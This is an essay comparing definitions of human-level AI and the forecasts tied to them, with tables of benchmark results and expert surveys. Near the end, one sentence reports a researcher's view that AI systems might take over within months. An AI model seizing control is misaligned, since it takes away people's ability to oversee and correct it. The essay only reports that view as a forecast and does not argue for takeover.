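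Results on freelance work are evidence that AI's open-ended ability has improved. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and records how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Freelance projects are easier than research in one respect, because the client has already decided what to make. Kapoor and colleagues may therefore be right about choosing problems and judging one's own work, even though AI is improving quickly at work with a clear brief.

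The ten-domain score would hardly reflect such a gap, so a machine could score 100% and still be poor at deciding what to work on. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their tests as "well-scoped tasks", and most, such as arithmetic or recalling a story, have answers that are easy to mark.

### The definitions applied to the systems of late 2026

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". According to the paper, neither gave a definition or a test.

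One could argue that Astra has human-level intelligence by the standard we apply to one another. No single person can do everything that people can do, and we don't deny that a poet is intelligent because she can't write software. Astra can write both poems and software, solve research-level mathematics problems, and learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need.

The defence is strong against anyone who keeps raising the standard, and it makes a fair case that the models have met Legg's standard. But we also count the poet as intelligent because she could learn programming if a job required it, and would still know it a year later. The evidence that models can learn in this lasting way is much weaker. The defence must also stick to one system. AGI Society notes that OpenAI announced a proof of a famous problem about fluids that September, but a stronger internal model had found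 it and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

| Definition | Evidence from the latest systems | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult in ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. Later models reason better, but their lasting memory relies largely on notes | Probably not |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on unfamiliar games with its reasoning preserved, 70.3% without | For such games, nearly; for any skill, not shown |
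| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects; no model met Epoch AI's employee standard | No |
| Legg: what people can typically do | Models exceed most people at writing, mathematics and programming; learning a job over months is in doubt | Arguable |
| Hassabis: the full range of human cognition | Models proved the Riemann hypothesis, but reviewers rejected agents' research papers | No |
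| Goldfeder and colleagues: learning to exceed people at anything important | Superhuman at some mathematics, weak at designing useful evaluations | No |

The same result counts differently depending on the definition. Failing to write a publishable paper counts against an AI on Hassabis's standard but hardly at all on Legg's, since most people couldn't write one either. The Riemann proof adds nothing to the ten-domain score but counts for a great deal on Hassabis's definition. Even so, it covers only part of what Einstein did, because Einstein also chose the problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies in that autumn's mathematical work. ARC Prize is planning its next test around this "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new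 ones. In January 2026, Hassabis called AI systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The proofs since then show much more progress toward that level in solving problems than in posing them.

OpenAI's definition is the hardest to apply consistently over time, because the market changes what counts as valuable work. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations. Machines took over that work completely, calculation became almost free, and people moved to other jobs. If this keeps happening, machines could take over one task after another while most of the work people are still paid for remains work that machines do badly, because machines would already have taken over the rest. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. There may be no clear milestone to reach under OpenAI's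 definition.

It also matters whether "outperform" takes account of price. A machine that does a job slightly worse than a person for a hundredth of the cost could still replace that person. Astra's ARC scores don't show whether it meets OpenAI's standard, and EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks.

Human-level intelligence is not one definite target. Hendrycks and colleagues, and ARC Prize, have each defined part of it precisely enough to measure, but each definition leaves out much of it.

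### What the definitions leave out

A brain does more than any of these definitions cover. It controls a body, produces hunger and fear, and makes a person care about others. A definition can reasonably leave out one of these functions if the abilities it covers can work without that function. The omission is a mistake if they can't, or if people then treat the definition as a measure of everything a person can do.

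*Bodily control.* One standard list has 16 broad human abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Excluding these abilities is defensible, because machines have proved theorems without bodies, but the stated reason is poor, because movement also depends on the brain. To catch a ball, the brain has to predict where it will go and time the hand, and people with a damaged cerebellum can miss even when their arms are strong.

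*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the opposite choice and gives the senses and movement half the weight:

generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

A model with perfect cognitive scores and a sensorimotor score of zero would get 0.5 on this measure. Hendrycks and colleagues count vision and hearing, but a model could score 100% on their measure without a sense of touch or control over a body. Which measure is better depends on whether the work is mental, like mathematics, or physical, like plumbing. OpenAI's definition includes plumbing because it is economically valuable, so robots' uneven progress with household work is evidence against the definition having been met.

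None of the six definitions mentions emotion, yet the man in Sutskever's example who lost his emotions could do well in most of the ten domains and still make terrible decisions. If people use emotions to judge early on whether a plan is going well, as Sutskever suspects, then leaving them out could be a mistake for any definition that includes long, open-ended work. The lack of emotions might also help explain the models' poor judgement in research, but that is speculation, and the shortage of automatic rewards is a simpler explanation. Training models on enough human feedback about research plans could help distinguish the two explanations. If it gave them good judgement, they had not been missing anything like an emotion, unless the training had produced a substitute for one.

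Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a machine can work out what people believe and want, but not whether it cares. This is a sound choice for most tasks, since a tutor who understands why a pupil is confused can help without feeling anything. But a human-level score doesn't show that the machine will have human motives. It's easy to assume that it does, because people usually have both the understanding and the concern.

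People decide for themselves much of what they do, out of curiosity, boredom or ambition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that the ten-domain definition excludes acting on one's own initiative and does not state whether performing when prompted is enough. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing initiative because the player has to work out the goal, although somebody still has to start the game. OpenAI requires "highly autonomous" systems, which could mean anything from finishing a week's work unsupervised to choosing the work. A company might want only the first and deliberately leave out the second. But a machine that did what Einstein did in 1911 would have to choose its own work, because nobody had assigned him the problem.

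## What the choice of target does to forecasts

A slight change in how the target is worded can move a forecast of human-level AI by decades. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues measured this effect in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and put different questions to random groups. One group of 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups had to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

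| Average forecast | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but the researchers put it 69 years later. Earlier surveys found a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to do every task in about 45 years and every occupation in 122 years.

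Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. The question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The group asked about occupations had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job that would be among the last to be automated. In a preprint of the study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. However, the jobs most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, which is evidence against this explanation.

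Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Half the researchers gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about every task, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, although both groups were given the same definition.

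This effect can occur even with a target as definite as human extinction by 2100. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 forum post, describes an earlier survey in which people put the chance at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with some other risks as examples, their estimate was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

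A clearly worded forecast can still be wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), more than 1,000 researchers who answered a similar survey in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054. AI solved one of these problems in September 2026 and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November, more than 25 years before the 2024 survey's median.

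### Current dates and what they count

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of AI scientists, economists and others who regularly answer questions about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates they gave for AGI in spring 2026, under a much more careful definition. This definition requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a system on sale to the public can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

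The panel's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. That makes the chance of AGI by 2050 about 40%, and the year in which it passes 50% is closer to 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions. The experts were also forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when it would first exist. A footnote in the same article describes the target as a system that beats "the top human performance", which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

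Forecasting websites set stricter tests. Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, requires a single system to meet several requirements. According to Longterm Wiki, these include passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who try hard to expose the machine, showing expertise in many fields, and assembling a model Ferrari from written instructions. A language model that could prove theorems but had no robot arm would fail the Ferrari test. Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, requires no robot. In October 2025, Metaculus users forecast 2033 for the full version and 2027 for the weak one.

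The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This means roughly that an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

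| Forecaster | What counts as success | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | An agent that can do what people typically do mentally | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Automated AI researchers better than the best human team | 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | Turing test, broad expertise and the model car | 2033 |
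| Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, April 2026 | The same criteria as Metaculus | 2036 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Better than most professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |

Forecasts differ partly because their targets differ. Legg expects full AGI, which includes exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between late 2030 and late 2033, one to five years later than Hassabis expects it. Legg's headline date is earlier than Hassabis's, but he expects full AGI later, and the gap between them on that target is probably wider than the gap between their headline dates.

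The difference in targets can't explain why the LEAP experts' date is some twenty years later than Hassabis's. Their definition leaves out physical work and doesn't require anything like Einstein's discoveries, so it is arguably easier to satisfy than his. They answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of that autumn, and some of them have probably changed their minds since. Legg has changed his forecast. In September he was still giving a 50% chance by 2028, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). By late November, Digg reported, he had raised it to a provisional 65% with an earlier deadline.

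Experts disagree even when they share a definition and a date. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the LEAP experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. A better definition would remove some of the disagreement about AGI, but people would still disagree widely about how fast AI is improving.

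### What became of Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report shows how a forecast can go wrong even when its author thinks hard about the target. She took a weighted average of several estimates of the computation that transformative AI would need, compared it with the growth in computation developers could afford, and arrived at a median date of around 2050. By 2022 she had moved that date to 2040.

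In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed her reasoning and concluded that the anchors had done little harm. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices had been quite accurate. Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become only 30% more efficient each year. The actual gain was about 200%, so the same result took about a third as much computation as the year before.

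Cotra admitted that she had spent the least time on this part. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition networks, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a goal that nobody had reached. Her 30% a year means that the computation needed halves roughly every 32 months, compared with under eight months at the observed rate. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

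Together with the growth in hardware and spending, her assumptions made computing effectively 3.6 times as plentiful each year, while the real figure was 10.7. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate, the time needed is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

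A mistake in the target matters less. At the faster rate, an anchor a thousand times too high delays the forecast by only three years. Alexander finds that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, hardly changes the result.

That is true of Cotra's average, in which the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, but not of a forecast that relies on only one of them. The lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP and the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take more than 16 years to close even at the faster rate. Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, not Cotra's 10⁴¹. The difference shifts a forecast based on that anchor alone by about four years, but it has very little effect on an average that gives the anchor a weight of 10%.

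In a later version of the model, which the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023, AI also speeds up its own development. With the measured growth rates, this version gives a date of 2030. Alexander takes the new date as a sign that the method was sound, because it matches what people now expect. That match is weak support for the forecast, since current expectations could be wrong too.

The verdict on Cotra also depends on the target. She forecast AI that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but Alexander grades her on AGI. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Someone using her original definition could argue that the 2050s are still possible, though the speed of progress since 2020 makes a date that late hard to defend.

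Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he expected a break with existing algorithms. Alexander thinks no such break had occurred by 2026. The closest candidate was the discovery, around 2024, that models do better when they compute for longer before answering, which he considers too small to count. Yudkowsky's objection has therefore been a poor account so far of how AI would progress. He was closer to right in emphasizing algorithms, which improved far more than Cotra allowed for, but at a rate that forecasters could measure and extrapolate.

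Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that AI would arrive sooner, either because existing methods worked quickly or because people who found them too slow would invent others. The first seems to be happening, which supports his date more than his reasons for distrusting the anchors. Other critics came closer to the actual fault. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported numbers, such as the one for algorithmic progress. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn said she should have used ranges for such numbers. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as people now expect, and using ranges would probably have raised that figure.

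### What an unclear target does

People who seem to agree or disagree about AGI may be answering different questions. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027", the same year that the AI Futures Project gives. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich does not define the term. The AI Futures Project predicts that machines will take over research inside AI companies, which could happen even if no robot can load a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. One prediction could therefore come true without the other.

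A vague target also lets people decide afterwards whether a prediction succeeded. Benaich grades his predictions each year, and for 2025 he gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses. He says a prediction with several conditions has to satisfy all of them, which is a good rule but can't be applied to a prediction with no conditions. At the end of 2027, he could cite Jensen Huang to argue that AGI had arrived, and a critic could cite the dishwasher to argue that it hadn't.

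OpenAI once had a strong reason to settle the matter, because its agreement with Microsoft contained terms that depended on AGI. When reporters asked Greg Brockman in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that it has become a marketing term. Huang, whose company makes the chips that AI runs on, declared that month that AGI had arrived, for the second time that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Legg rejected both men's claims and doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's own definition.

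AI can have large effects before it meets anyone's definition of AGI. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3-fold to threefold, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up the work about 1.7-fold. Even the low end of METR's range would matter to anyone planning safety work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. If he is right, it would be a serious mistake to wait for agreement on what counts as AGI.

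Schools have a smaller version of the same problem. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) judges that Astra is not AGI but argues that it could still make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete. A teacher who sets essays as homework needs to know whether a model can write them, and models have been able to do so for some time.

### Forecasting one ability at a time

One reply to the complaint about vague targets is to leave AGI undefined and forecast the particular abilities that matter for people's decisions. A hospital can ask when a model will read scans reliably, and a government can ask when one will find security flaws that experts miss. Another advantage is that events can prove such forecasts wrong while there is still time to learn from the mistake.

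Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he had forecast a rate between the slower and faster trends. After seeing the results, he stopped doing this, and his later forecasts were better. Someone who had predicted only "AGI in 2040" would have had no scores to compare with their forecast and learn from.

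*AI 2027* made many specific predictions, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could measure how far reality had fallen behind their scenario. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most other forecasters underestimated progress. LEAP experts expected scores on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

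The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows how to add the abilities up. The AI Futures Project previously used the length of the software tasks that models could complete to predict when AI would automate programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that they don't know what length would be enough, or even whether any finite length would be. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up human programmers, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder to measure.

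Good short-term forecasts also don't settle who is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that, in a survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores lead to machines that can do whole jobs. Forecasts of single abilities are therefore the better guide for someone deciding what to do next year, but someone choosing a career that will last until 2065 also has to consider whether machines will be able to do whole jobs.

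### The same evidence under four targets

Suppose four engineers look at the same evidence in December 2026. AI systems have proved the Riemann hypothesis and learned unfamiliar games as quickly as people do. Robots fold clothes well in strangers' homes but are slow with dishes. A model based on a fly's wiring predicts how the fly feeds and grooms, but nobody has built a simulated worm that does everything a real one does.

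The engineer who wants a *match in performance* has the most reason to expect success soon. Machines already match people in much of mathematics and programming. For most other desk work, a date around 2030 seems more likely than the LEAP experts' 2050, because forecasters have repeatedly expected measurable abilities to arrive later than they did. The main reason to doubt the earlier date is that machines may be improving more slowly at choosing problems and learning a job over months, which are hard to measure. If the target includes cooking and plumbing, the evidence supports a later date but doesn't show how much later.

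The mathematical proofs provide almost no evidence about when to expect a *copy of the learning method*. The systems that produced them learned from far more words than any child hears, and nobody has shown that the brain uses the same learning rules. A discovery could come next year if the brain relies on one general principle, as Sutskever suspects, or take decades if it relies on many, so no date has much support.

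Research on the fly offers some encouragement to an engineer who wants a *copy of the inborn endowment*, because the fly's wiring was enough to predict several behaviours that it probably doesn't have to learn. But the human brainstem and hypothalamus may contain hundreds of separate circuits, and researchers can't silence them one by one in a newborn baby to see what each does. It is reasonable to expect good copies of an insect's instincts long before good copies of a human's, without predicting a year for either.

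A *structural copy* of a fly is plausible within a decade or so, but a copy of a human brain is unlikely within two decades with anything like present methods.

The four expectations are linked. If automated researchers arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project predicts, they could trace neurons, propose learning rules and design better microscopes much faster than people do now. But they would still have to wait for factories to build the microscopes and for animals to grow up, so reaching the first target early should bring the other three forward by less than it might seem.
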